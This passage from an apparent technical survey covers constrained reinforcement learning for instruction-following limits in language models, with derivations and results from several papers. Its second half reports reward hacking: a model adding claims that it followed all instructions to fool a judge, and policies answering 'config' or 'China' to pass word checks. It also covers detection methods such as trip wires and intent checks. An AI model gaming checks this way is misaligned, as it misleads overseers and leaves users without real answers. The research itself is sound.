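Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, describe two alternatives. A uniform constraint applies to every response, which they consider difficult to achieve in practice. A chance constraint requires only that responses comply with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. That probability is the average of a pass/fail check, so the Lagrangian method still works. If $V$ is the share of responses in a batch that break their limits and $\varepsilon$ is the share the developer will tolerate, each violation costs $\lambda$ and the multiplier follows

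$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V - \varepsilon)\big).$$

Each prompt can have its own limit, because the program checks each response against the number in its prompt. This seems to suit stated limits much better than an average budget does, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Dhillon and colleagues trained a model this way. Even with this check, an overall violation rate of 5% could mean that the policy fails almost every time on one prompt in twenty.

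### Ranges and barriers

Keeping length within a range requires two constraints, a minimum and a maximum. Dhillon and colleagues show why a weighted sum of two rewards can't enforce both. The natural reward for the minimum is the length $L$, and for the maximum it is $-L$. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the sum is $(w_1 - w_2)L$, which rewards ever longer answers if $w_1$ is larger, ever shorter ones if $w_2$ is larger, and has no effect if they are equal. If the minimum and maximum are treated as separate constraints, each becomes active only when the average length approaches its bound.

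They enforce the bounds without learning multipliers. Let $C_i$ be the amount by which the average response breaks constraint $i$, so that a negative value means there is room to spare. A logarithmic barrier adds a cost that rises steeply as $C_i$ approaches zero, which has the same effect as a multiplier of

$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{\mu}{k\,\max(-C_i,\; \mu^2)}$$

for $k$ constraints. With $\mu = 0.1$ and two constraints, an average 10 tokens inside a bound gives a multiplier of 0.005, and an average outside it gives 5. The program gradually reduces $\mu$ during training, which makes the barrier steeper.

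Dhillon and colleagues combined this with supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on a dataset of instructional conversations. Without constraints, responses averaged 121.6 tokens. The constrained models all landed in their ranges:

| Range in tokens | Average length |
|---|---|
| 50 to 75 | 64.4 |
| 75 to 100 | 88.2 |
| 100 to 125 | 111.7 |
| 125 to 150 | 126.5 |

These are averages again, so they don't show how many individual responses fell in the range. The measure of quality is also indirect. Dhillon and colleagues checked how well each model predicted the responses in held-out conversations and found almost no change. This shows the model hadn't lost its ability to do the task, but nobody rated the shorter answers it wrote.

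They avoided learned multipliers mainly because training was extremely sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. When Liu and colleagues varied LACONIC's step size tenfold, however, accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%. The two teams trained different models on different tasks, so both may be right.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, side with Dhillon and colleagues, reporting that a poorly tuned multiplier can oscillate or make the updates too cautious. They also swap the goal and the constraint, so their method shortens reasoning as long as accuracy stays close to that of a frozen reference model. Each step compares the two models' accuracy on the same batch. If the policy's accuracy is too far below the reference model's, the update targets only accuracy. Otherwise, it targets only length.

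This gate applies to the whole batch, and the developer doesn't have to choose a weight or a target length. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy got worse on 20% of the problems whose solutions became shorter, compared with 29% and 34% for two methods with hand-set length rules.

### Stopping a reward before it does harm

The constraints so far limit length. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, constrain the quality rewards in the same way, because any of them can become a poor measure of quality if the policy optimizes it too far.

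They trained GPT-2, a small early model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, a separate evaluation score rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. They call this turning point a *proxy point*. The two rewards were correlated, and the best pair of values differed from their separate proxy points, so a developer can't find the thresholds one reward at a time.

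Maximizing both rewards while capping each at its proxy point did worse than two other versions. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that training was unstable because the objective pushes a reward up while the constraint pushes it down. The better versions aim to stay close to the reference policy and treat the rewards as constraints. One requires each reward to reach at least its proxy point. The other, which did slightly better, requires each reward to match its proxy point, and the reward's multiplier can become negative to push it back down. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

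For a word limit, this would mean training until, say, 95% of answers comply, then keeping the model as close to the original as that compliance rate allows. However, the experiment offers only modest support for this approach. Its evaluation score averaged automatic text measures, with no human ratings, and finding the proxy points took ten training runs.

### What the KL penalty does to compliance

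Both of the better versions rely on closeness to the reference policy to protect quality. The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, introduced with RLHF above, shows what that protection amounts to. To derive it, leave the prompt out of the notation and write the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

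Now let $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The right-hand side becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

With a pass/fail reward, every answer that complies gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and every other answer gets 1. If the reference policy complies with probability $p$, the ideal policy complies with probability $p^*$, where

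$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the model starts at 5% compliance and $\beta = 0.2$. The odds of compliance rise from 0.053 to $0.053 \times 148 \approx 7.8$, a probability of about 89%. With $\beta = 1$, compliance reaches only 12.5%. The result also depends on the starting rate. On a prompt where the model complies 0.1% of the time, $\beta = 0.2$ raises compliance to only 13%, so a single penalty leaves the hardest limits mostly unmet.

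As before, the proportions among complying answers don't change at the optimum, but average quality can still fall if complying answers are worse on average than the others. For example, if complying answers average 0.5 in quality and the others 0.8, raising compliance from 5% to 89% lowers average quality from about 0.79 to 0.53. Any further loss comes from training that departs from the optimum.

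That can happen in several ways. The policy learns from a limited number of rollouts, so good but rare answers may never appear. In the simplified model of Shang and colleagues, the more common of two equally rewarded answers also gains faster, which distorts their proportions during training. Some training programs also replace the reference policy as they run. LACONIC's algorithm does this at the start of each iteration, so the penalty restrains only the movement since the last replacement. This may partly explain why the penalty didn't prevent the collapse with the linear cost.

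### Starting from the constraint

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, reach the same formula by starting instead from requirements on the model's output. They then find the distribution that meets these requirements with the smallest KL divergence from the original model $a$. The requirements can apply to every text, to the collection as a whole, or both. In their example, every text must be about sports and half the texts must mention a female character.

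If $\phi_i(x)$ measures property $i$ of text $x$, the solution has the form

$$p(x) \propto a(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big),$$

with each $\lambda_i$ chosen to meet its requirement. For a single pass/fail property, $\lambda$ plays the part of $1/\beta$. Asking for 89% compliance from a model that starts at 5% gives $\lambda = 5$, the same as $\beta = 0.2$, and asking for 99% gives about 7.5. So a developer can choose the compliance rate and calculate the penalty, at least for one prompt. For 100% compliance, $\lambda$ becomes infinite, and the solution is the original distribution restricted to texts that comply.

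The formula also shows the weakness of an average budget, which makes long answers rarer but doesn't rule out any length. If the property is length and the requirement is a lower average, every extra word multiplies a text's probability by the same factor, slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99, a 180-word answer loses about half its probability relative to a 100-word one.

In training, RLHF minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, which mainly penalizes the policy for writing texts that are unlikely under the target distribution $p$. A policy can keep this divergence small while no longer producing many of the answers that $p$ allows. Khalifa and colleagues instead minimize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, which penalizes the policy for omitting those answers, so their method is better suited to keeping a variety of complying answers. But under a strict requirement, as with pass/fail rewards,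 a sampled text that doesn't comply contributes nothing to the update, so training is slow if compliance is rare.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows that RLHF with a KL penalty is a special case of this distribution matching. He interprets it as Bayesian inference, in which the original model is the prior and the reward is evidence about what people want. He also extends the method from free text generation to models that respond to an input, and tests it on summarization, translation and code. A word limit needs that extension because each combination of request and limit has its own target distribution.

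## How models satisfy the check without answering

A high constraint score can hide two faults. The verifier may wrongly pass an answer that breaks the constraint. Or it may check the constraint correctly, but no part of the reward depends on the request, so a response can pass without answering. A better verifier fixes only the first fault, since even a perfect word counter would pass the empty 17-word answer about photosynthesis.

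### Misjudged constraints and ignored requests

A model can get a passing grade from a judge model by claiming that it followed the instructions. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick using rewards from a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Early in the experiments, Maverick started adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave those answers undeserved rewards.

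The researchers added two criteria to every list. One checks that the response is free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other checks that the last sentence is complete. They report that this solved the problem and that the artifacts and overlong answers returned when they removed the criteria. However, they give examples rather than rates. They also fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts. Its F1 score rose from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 means perfect agreement with people, so it still made many mistakes.

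Programs that check constraints can also give wrong results. If a program counts words by splitting the text only at spaces, a policy could fit 180 words under a 100-word limit by joining words with hyphens.

A model can also pass the check while ignoring the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, a request that it answered with a full explanation. Three judge models rated that answer 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the rating fell to 2.00. The reply contains five numbers, so the checking program correctly passed it.

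Such answers also distort public comparisons of models. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation service, rates instruction following using only IFBench's compliance scores.

### Compliance and quality in released models

Yoon and colleagues tested frontier models on IFBench and had the same three judges rate how well each answer served the request, ignoring the constraint. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to have lower quality ratings. The models also differ in size, training data and much else, so this correlation doesn't show what caused the lower ratings.

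Every model in the comparison did well when it received the request alone, so the low ratings were not simply a result of weak models. Adding the constraint lowered the ratings, and they fell most for the models that complied best. Each model answered both versions of the request, so the added constraint explains the drop.

Some of that drop is unavoidable, though. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best summary that follows this rule would be worse than one written freely, so a lower rating under a constraint is not by itself a sign of reward hacking.

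The OLMo 3 family of open models gives a more direct view of training, because checkpoints from before and after RLVR are public. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint complied more with the constraints but gave worse answers. The checkpoints in each pair differ only by the RLVR stage, but that stage also trained the models on other tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the decline came from rewarding compliance.

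### Five controlled training runs

To isolate the effect of the constraint reward, Yoon and colleagues ran IF-RLVR themselves, with the share of constraints met as the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell in all five runs, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 on a 10-point scale.

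The researchers also trained each model with the same settings but a modified reward called CALIF, their proposed fix, and average quality stayed at 4.59. So the training data and the optimizer didn't cause the decline.

When the original model's answer to a prompt failed the check and the trained model's answer passed, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. Part of this drop may come from having to meet a hard constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points when both answers passed, even though compliance had not improved. In one such case, the prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. The original model wrote a short, accurate explanation that met the constraint and scored 7. After training, its whole answer was "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

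The optimal policy under a KL penalty would have kept the average quality of the answers that passed the check before training, so actual training evidently moved away from that optimum.

Answers that failed the check probably got worse as well. At most 45% of answers passed after training, and even if each of those had lost 2.05 points, the overall average would have fallen by only 0.92. It fell by 1.55, so the failing answers must have lost roughly a point or more on average. The policy seems to have learned a terse style and used it even when it brought no reward.

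Compliance rose most and quality fell most for constraints on individual words, which were the hardest for the original models. Answers under these constraints also became much shorter. Across all of IFBench, Qwen3-1.7B's average response without reasoning shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

The pattern also appeared on ComplexBench, a benchmark that scores different kinds of requirement separately. In the table, "format" covers output format and length, and "utility" covers the answer's usefulness and factual correctness.

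| Model | Format before | Format after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 | 50.5 | 51.1 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 51.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 56.0 | 60.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 57.7 | 63.1 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 51.4 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |

Utility fell in every run, but much less for the models that reasoned first. Planning before responding may help a model meet a constraint and still answer, although the reasoning runs also used a higher learning rate and allowed longer responses.

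All the quality ratings in this study came from judge models rather than people. GPT-5.6 Sol alone rated the five training runs, with instructions to value depth and creativity, so it would tend to mark down short answers even when the constraint called for them. That could exaggerate the average decline in quality, but it can't explain answers like "config".

Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen the same trade-off in their IF-RLVR models. Given each prompt with the constraint removed, GPT-4.1 rated the original model's answers higher than the trained model's on both IFEval and IFBench. Because the two papers share an author and a judging prompt, evidence from another team is valuable.

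### Answers of 18 words

That evidence comes from *LIFT*, by Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) at the company AI21 Labs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the training constraints that accompany IFBench, with an all-or-nothing reward instead of the partial credit used in the five runs above. Every ten steps, they sampled answers to 200 held-out prompts. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390.

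The reward rose to its maximum. By step 390, 38% of the sampled answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times, the policy answered "China" and received full reward.

Goldstein and colleagues built an alternative training set, LIFT-Train, in which the reward also depends on content. Each of its 34,258 tasks asks for a document on a topic. Most tasks include an outline and *scoped constraints*, each of which is checked only against the section it is attached to. For example, in a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the origins of the event.

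Code checks the language and the word count, and a judge model checks the content. The score for a task with an outline is

$$R = 0.1\,\bar s + 0.9\,\bar b,$$

where $\bar s$ is the share of structural checks passed, such as matching the headings, and $\bar b$ is the share of all other constraints met. Goldstein and colleagues state that a document without meaningful content would score close to zero. Their formula is more lenient than that, because keyword, emoji and letter-case checks count toward $\bar b$ too. If half the constraints in $\bar b$ are of this kind, a document that meets only those and the structural checks scores 0.55. Adding the content still pays, though, and under IFTrain it earned nothing.

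With LIFT-Train, the median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no sampled answer under 30 words scored 0.8 or more. The table shows benchmark scores after 180 steps.

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

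Training on LIFT-Train avoided the collapse but barely improved the model's performance on the constraints in IFBench. The model gained less than one point on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which neither training set imitates. LIFT-Train also contains no word limits, so it would need additions to teach them.

The answer lengths are also hard to compare, because an 18-word answer could never pass for a document with several sections. To make the two sets more alike, Goldstein and colleagues trained on a version of LIFT-Train with no outline, where every constraint applies to the whole response. Answers didn't collapse there either, but those prompts still ask for documents, and on different topics from IFTrain's. The cleanest test would compare two training runs on the same prompts, one with the content requirements in the reward and one without.

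### How far the LIFT judge can be trusted

The large gain on LIFT-Bench, a test set of 784 tasks from the same generator, is hard to interpret because the same judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scores responses in both training and testing. People labelled 305 constraint-response pairs, accepting 227 and rejecting 78. The judge accepted 221 of the pairs that people had accepted, but also 45 of the 78 they had rejected. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on acceptances and rejections, was 0.73. A policy trained against this judge could therefore earn reward for responses that a person would reject.

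The judge was much worse when it had to find the relevant passage itself. Given the full prompt and the whole document, it accepted 292 of the 305 responses, and macro-F1 fell to 0.54. Showing a judge only the text that a criterion applies to is a simple improvement that other reward designs could include.

Scoping constraints to parts of the response also made the tasks easier for the models. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the tasks with outlines but only 0.71 on those where every constraint applied to the whole response, even though the tasks without outlines have far fewer constraints.

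### Adding a check on the answer

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest response to this kind of hacking, since it needs no new model, but it doesn't work well because it suppresses gains in constraint satisfaction along with the hacking. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty for Qwen3-1.7B until quality returned to its original 3.98, constraint satisfaction was only 23.0%, compared with 22.2% before training and 41.4% with the usual penalty.

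Pyatkin and colleagues instead added a reward model. For a verifier reward $V$ and a reward-model score $S$, their combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

They set the threshold at 7 because that was about the reward model's average score. The table compares this run with their main one. Both runs started from the Tülu 3 model after DPO. AlpacaEval 2 measures general quality.

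| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the loss in general quality, but only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench remained. (The run with the reward model sampled 8 rollouts per prompt instead of the standard 16, which may explain some of the difference.)

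Using a single threshold assumes that reward-model scores are comparable between prompts, which may not be true. When a prompt sets a word limit, the reward model's bias towards length could also keep a good 30-word answer below the threshold.

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, with the format shown as "<<title>>". A policy can copy this placeholder and pass a program that looks for the brackets. To prevent this, the paper adds IntentCheck, in which a judge model works out what the user wants and decides whether the response provides it. The reward is 1 if the response passes this check and every constraint check, and 0 otherwise.

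The next table gives the GRPO advantages of the three photosynthesis answers under a 100-word limit, assuming that the reward model and the intent check both correctly rate the empty answer as poor and the other two as good.

| Answer | Word count only | With reward model | With intent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 180 words | −1.41 | −0.98 | −0.71 |
| Empty, 17 words | 0.71 | −0.39 | −0.71 |
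| Good, 30 words | 0.71 | 1.37 | 1.41 |

Both repairs stop rewarding the empty answer in this group. If the group contains no good short answer, however, the reward-model version gives the empty answer 0.5 and the long one 0, so training reinforces the empty one. The intent check gives both 0, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Such a strict reward needs prompts that the policy can sometimes answer in full. Guo and colleagues had a model try each prompt several times and kept only those that were neither too easy nor too hard, which left 3,625 for training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 83.7% on IFEval after training with this selection, compared with 79.1% without it. Training on the selected prompts hardly changed the model's average over 12 general benchmarks, which went from 67.0 to 67.2.

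An intent check relies on a judge, so it can also be fooled. It makes the model less likely to ignore the request, but it reintroduces the risk that the judge will misjudge an answer, as happened with the answers containing self-praise. A weak judge can also lower the model's general performance. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct served as its own judge for both the constraints and the intent, its general average fell to 64.7.

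### Trip wires

Guo and colleagues measured hacking with *trip wires*, which are prompts designed to elicit shortcuts, paired with rules that detect those shortcuts. The rules check for copied placeholders, lists of dummy entries, meaningless repetition such as "p p p", and section markers with no section. The hack rate is the share of these prompts on which the response matches at least one rule.

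The trip wires never affect the reward. If they did, the policy could learn to avoid the patterns they detect while still ignoring the request, and the hack rate would stop being informative.

Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The rate peaked at 65.7% in a run with program checks alone, and without IntentCheck it was high even with a KL penalty. Yet a model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any model they trained with it. Choosing between the runs by IFEval score would therefore have meant picking one that often hacked the checks.

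A policy can have a low hack rate and still fail to answer its prompts, because trip wires catch only the shortcuts their designers thought of. For example, "China" and "config" match none of the four patterns.

### A checking procedure

The studies suggest a way to test whether a rise in compliance is real, starting with saved answers from the original model to the same prompts, with the same sampling settings.

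The developer first has a judge rate answers from the original and trained models, showing it the request without the constraint. If the trained model's ratings are lower, the constraint itself may explain some of the drop. To estimate how much, the developer can resample the original model until an answer passes the check, then have those answers rated too. Their ratings show how well the original model could already answer within the constraint, so if the trained model scores lower, training has reduced quality more than the constraint required. This comparison also reduces the effect of a judge's preference for long answers, because both sets obey the same limit. People should rate a sample of the answers to test the judge.

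The developer then groups the ratings by whether each prompt's answer passed the check before and after training. For prompts whose answers pass only after training, any drop in ratings shows how much quality was lost in gaining compliance. A drop is a clearer warning sign for prompts whose answers passed both times, because those answers already complied.

Length and repetition take little compute to measure, so both can be plotted throughout training. In the IFTrain run, the shrinking median length would have revealed the problem by step 180, when the reward looked perfect. A plot of length isn't enough, because hacking can also lengthen answers. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the answer to a question about flower prices had to contain at least 972 words and several keywords, and the policy repeated the keywords in bold. Yoon and colleagues saw something similar with an experimental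 reward that favoured predictable text. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. For prompts with word limits, length is better plotted as a fraction of the limit, so that a change in the mix of prompts doesn't look like a change in the policy.

Tests on unseen constraints show whether the policy has learned more than the training checks, but not whether it answers the request. IF-RLVR raised IFBench scores in all five controlled runs while quality fell. The developer should also rate quality on the test prompts and include a benchmark that scores content, such as AdvancedIF or ComplexBench.

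Finally, someone has to read the answers. A random sample shows what users will typically get, but hacking is easiest to spot in the full-reward answers that are shortest or have the lowest quality ratings. Any new shortcut readers find can be monitored in later runs, provided the monitoring check stays out of the reward.

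## Rewards that compare a response with a baseline

The second kind of contrastive proxy reward compares each rollout with a baseline during training, whereas preference pairs put the comparison between a good and a bad response into the training data. "Contrastive reward" is a loose name for a family of such designs, none of which has become standard. The baseline may be the score of an answer from the original model, the policy's own output probabilities on a prompt without the constraint, or the likelihood of answers saved before training. These baselines produce very different rewards, two of which push the policy in nearly opposite directions.

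### Subtracting the score of a reference answer

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, chose the simplest baseline. Before PPO starts, the supervised model writes $k$ answers to each training prompt, and the reward model scores them. During training, a response $y$ to prompt $x$ earns only its improvement on their average:

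$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, y_j^{\text{base}}).$$

A response that scores 3.2 against a baseline of 2.5 earns 0.7. A response to another prompt that scores 5.0 against a baseline of 5.4 earns −0.4. The second response has a much higher raw score but earns less because it did worse than the original model on the same prompt.

Subtracting the baseline removes any offset that the reward model adds to every answer to a prompt. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that such an offset changes PPO's update but not DPO's. In principle, PPO's value model learns the offset and removes it, but slowly and imperfectly, so subtracting a measured baseline leaves it less to learn.

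Subtracting the baseline also gives zero a meaning, because a positive score then means that a response beats the original model's average. This would make a rule like Rufus-Air's length penalty less arbitrary.

In GRPO, the same subtraction does nothing. Every rollout in a group answers the same prompt, so every reward loses the same amount $b$, and

$$(r_i - b) - \operatorname{mean}(r_1 - b,\dots,r_G - b) = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

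The standard deviation doesn't change either. Three rollouts with scores of 3.2, 2.9 and 2.3 get advantages of 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34 with or without subtracting a baseline of 2.5. A baseline can affect GRPO only if the reward uses it in some other way, as GR3 does by passing the difference through a logistic function.

Subtracting the baseline or the group mean does not correct a reward model that scores the wrong answer higher. If the limit is 100 words and the model scores a 180-word answer 0.8 above a 100-word one, subtracting the same amount from both scores leaves the gap at 0.8.

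Shen and colleagues claim more than this. They argue that the subtraction makes training robust to an unreliable reward model, and they offer a theorem for scores of 0 or 1. Let $c_0$ be the probability that the reward model passes a bad answer and $c_1$ the probability that it fails a good one. With $r^*=1$ for a policy answer that is truly good, the theorem puts the expected contrastive reward at

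$$(1-c_0-c_1)\cdot\Pr(r \neq r^{\text{base}})\cdot\big(2\Pr(r^*=1)-1\big).$$

This formula can't hold in general. At the start of training, the policy and the baseline model are identical, so the expected difference is zero. But if 90% of answers are good and the reward model makes no mistakes, the formula gives $1 \times 0.18 \times 0.8 = 0.144$. The proof assumes that the two scores agree equally often whether the policy's answer is good or bad. In this example, they agree 90% of the time when the policy's answer is good and 10% when it is bad.

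A simpler calculation shows what the subtraction does. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers and a share $p_b$ of the baseline answers are good, and the error rates are the same for both, the expected difference is

$$(1-c_0-c_1)(p-p_b).$$

Errors shrink the reward for a real improvement, and if $c_0+c_1$ exceeds 1, the reward favours getting worse. The same factor multiplies $p$ when no baseline is subtracted, so subtracting one does not make the reward more accurate.

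The method still did better than ordinary PPO in tests with Llama 7B models. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts were tied or inconsistent. The method's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 17.7 percentage points for harmlessness, 28.0 for summaries and 6.1 for a separate safety dataset. For helpfulness, the paper gives a lead of 23.0 points in one table and 18.5 in another, and its outcomes for summaries add up to 103%, so the exact size of the leads is doubtful. The lead in helpfulness grew with the number of baseline answers per prompt, from 2.9 points with one to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five.

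Some of the lead may come from a change in how PPO scales rewards. Shen and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation slowed learning, so they dropped that step. They multiplied the contrastive reward by the ratio of the average original reward to the average contrastive reward, to put both on the same scale. Early in training the average contrastive reward is close to zero, which can make this multiplier very large. If that average is slightly negative while the original rewards are positive, the published formula reverses the sign of every contrastive reward.

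### Comparing the prompt with and without the constraint

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, use a baseline that needs no reference answer. They trained models to write plans, and their reward measures how much the policy's output depends on the constraints in the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{task}}(x,y) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x_{\setminus C})\big).$$

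Here $x$ is the full prompt and $x_{\setminus C}$ is the same prompt without the constraints. For the photosynthesis prompt, $x_{\setminus C}$ would lack "in at most 100 words". The task reward is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 otherwise.

The policy generates rollouts for the full prompt only. The training program then runs the policy over the same text with the shortened prompt and compares the probabilities. If a word has a probability of 0.6 with the constraint and 0.2 without it, the log of the ratio is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A word that is equally likely either way adds nothing. In the GRPO version, the new term and the KL penalty are separate terms in the training objective, outside the group normalization, each with a weight of 0.001.

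The table compares CARL with GRPO on the task reward alone. In BlocksWorld, the model must give a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks without breaking rules such as moving only one block at a time. In TravelPlanner, it must write an itinerary that fits a budget and other preferences, and the score is the percentage of plans that meet every constraint. T-Eval tests plans for using software tools and is scored by F1.

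| Model and training | BlocksWorld | TravelPlanner | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 31.2 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, task reward | 73.8 | 45.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, CARL | 77.2 | 56.1 | 88.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 1.4 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, task reward | 42.0 | 5.6 | 86.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CARL | 52.6 | 11.7 | 87.5 |

CARL leads in every comparison, but most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The 11-point gain for Qwen3-8B on TravelPlanner is 20 more successful plans out of 180. Its 3.4-point gain on BlocksWorld, measured on 500 problems, is small enough to be due to chance.

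Two other tests make the effect more believable. When Qi and colleagues removed the goal from the second prompt instead of the constraints, Qwen3-8B's BlocksWorld accuracy fell to 70.4%, below the result with the task reward alone. The gain therefore depends on what the second prompt leaves out. They also flipped 10% of the task rewards at random, which lowered accuracy to 66.4% with ordinary GRPO and 74.4% with CARL.

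The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned nothing from the task reward because its rollouts didn't succeed. With CARL it improved gradually, since the comparison still provides a signal when every rollout in a group fails. CARL's extra pass over each rollout made training steps about 10% slower. Doubling the number of rollouts without CARL made each step 66% slower and reached only 75.0%.

### Inflating the comparison

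CARL's extra term measures whether the constraint changes the output, so a policy could raise the score without obeying the constraint. For example, it could write 300 words whenever the prompt sets a 100-word limit, as long as it writes something else when there is no limit. It could also open every answer to a constrained prompt with a stock phrase that it never uses elsewhere. Because a KL divergence has no upper bound, the score can always go higher.

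Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might exploit the comparison term, and they rely on the ordinary KL penalty to prevent this. That worked at low weights, but with ten times their usual weight on the comparison, accuracy on BlocksWorld fell far below that of ordinary GRPO. A version that squared the differences in log-probability trained normally for about 120 steps, then collapsed as the comparison score rose sharply, and ended at 0.2% accuracy.

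This failure is better documented in models that read images. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for depending on the picture by comparing its output probabilities with and without a mask over much of the image. A suitable weight on this reward raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 47.9% to 49.9%, but doubling the weight lowered it to 34.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed even at the lower weight and began writing unrelated words in the middle of its reasoning.

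The policy chose words more randomly as the collapse began, both with and without the mask. Penalizing this randomness in both cases prevented the collapse and gave the larger model an average of 61.7%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary GRPO. A heavier KL penalty also prevented the collapse, but raised the average only to 60.4%.

CARL's task reward checks the whole plan, a protection that a word-limit reward would lack. If a developer added the comparison to IF-RLVR, where the main reward checks only the constraints, the one-word answer "config" would again receive the full verifier reward. It would probably also receive a large bonus, because it is a very unlikely answer when the request omits the constraint.

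### The term that the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues treat that unlikelihood as a warning sign. Their reward, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), starts from the probability of a response $y$ given a request $x$ and constraints $c$, where $x$ now means the request alone. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid x,c) = \frac{p(c\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(c\mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so the most probable response is the one that maximizes

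$$\log p(c\mid x,y) + \log p(y\mid x).$$

The first term concerns whether the response meets the constraints, and the verifier is a proxy for it. The second term is the likelihood of the response as an answer to the request alone. IF-RLVR's reward has no equivalent of this second term, so a policy can get the maximum reward with text that nobody would expect as an answer.

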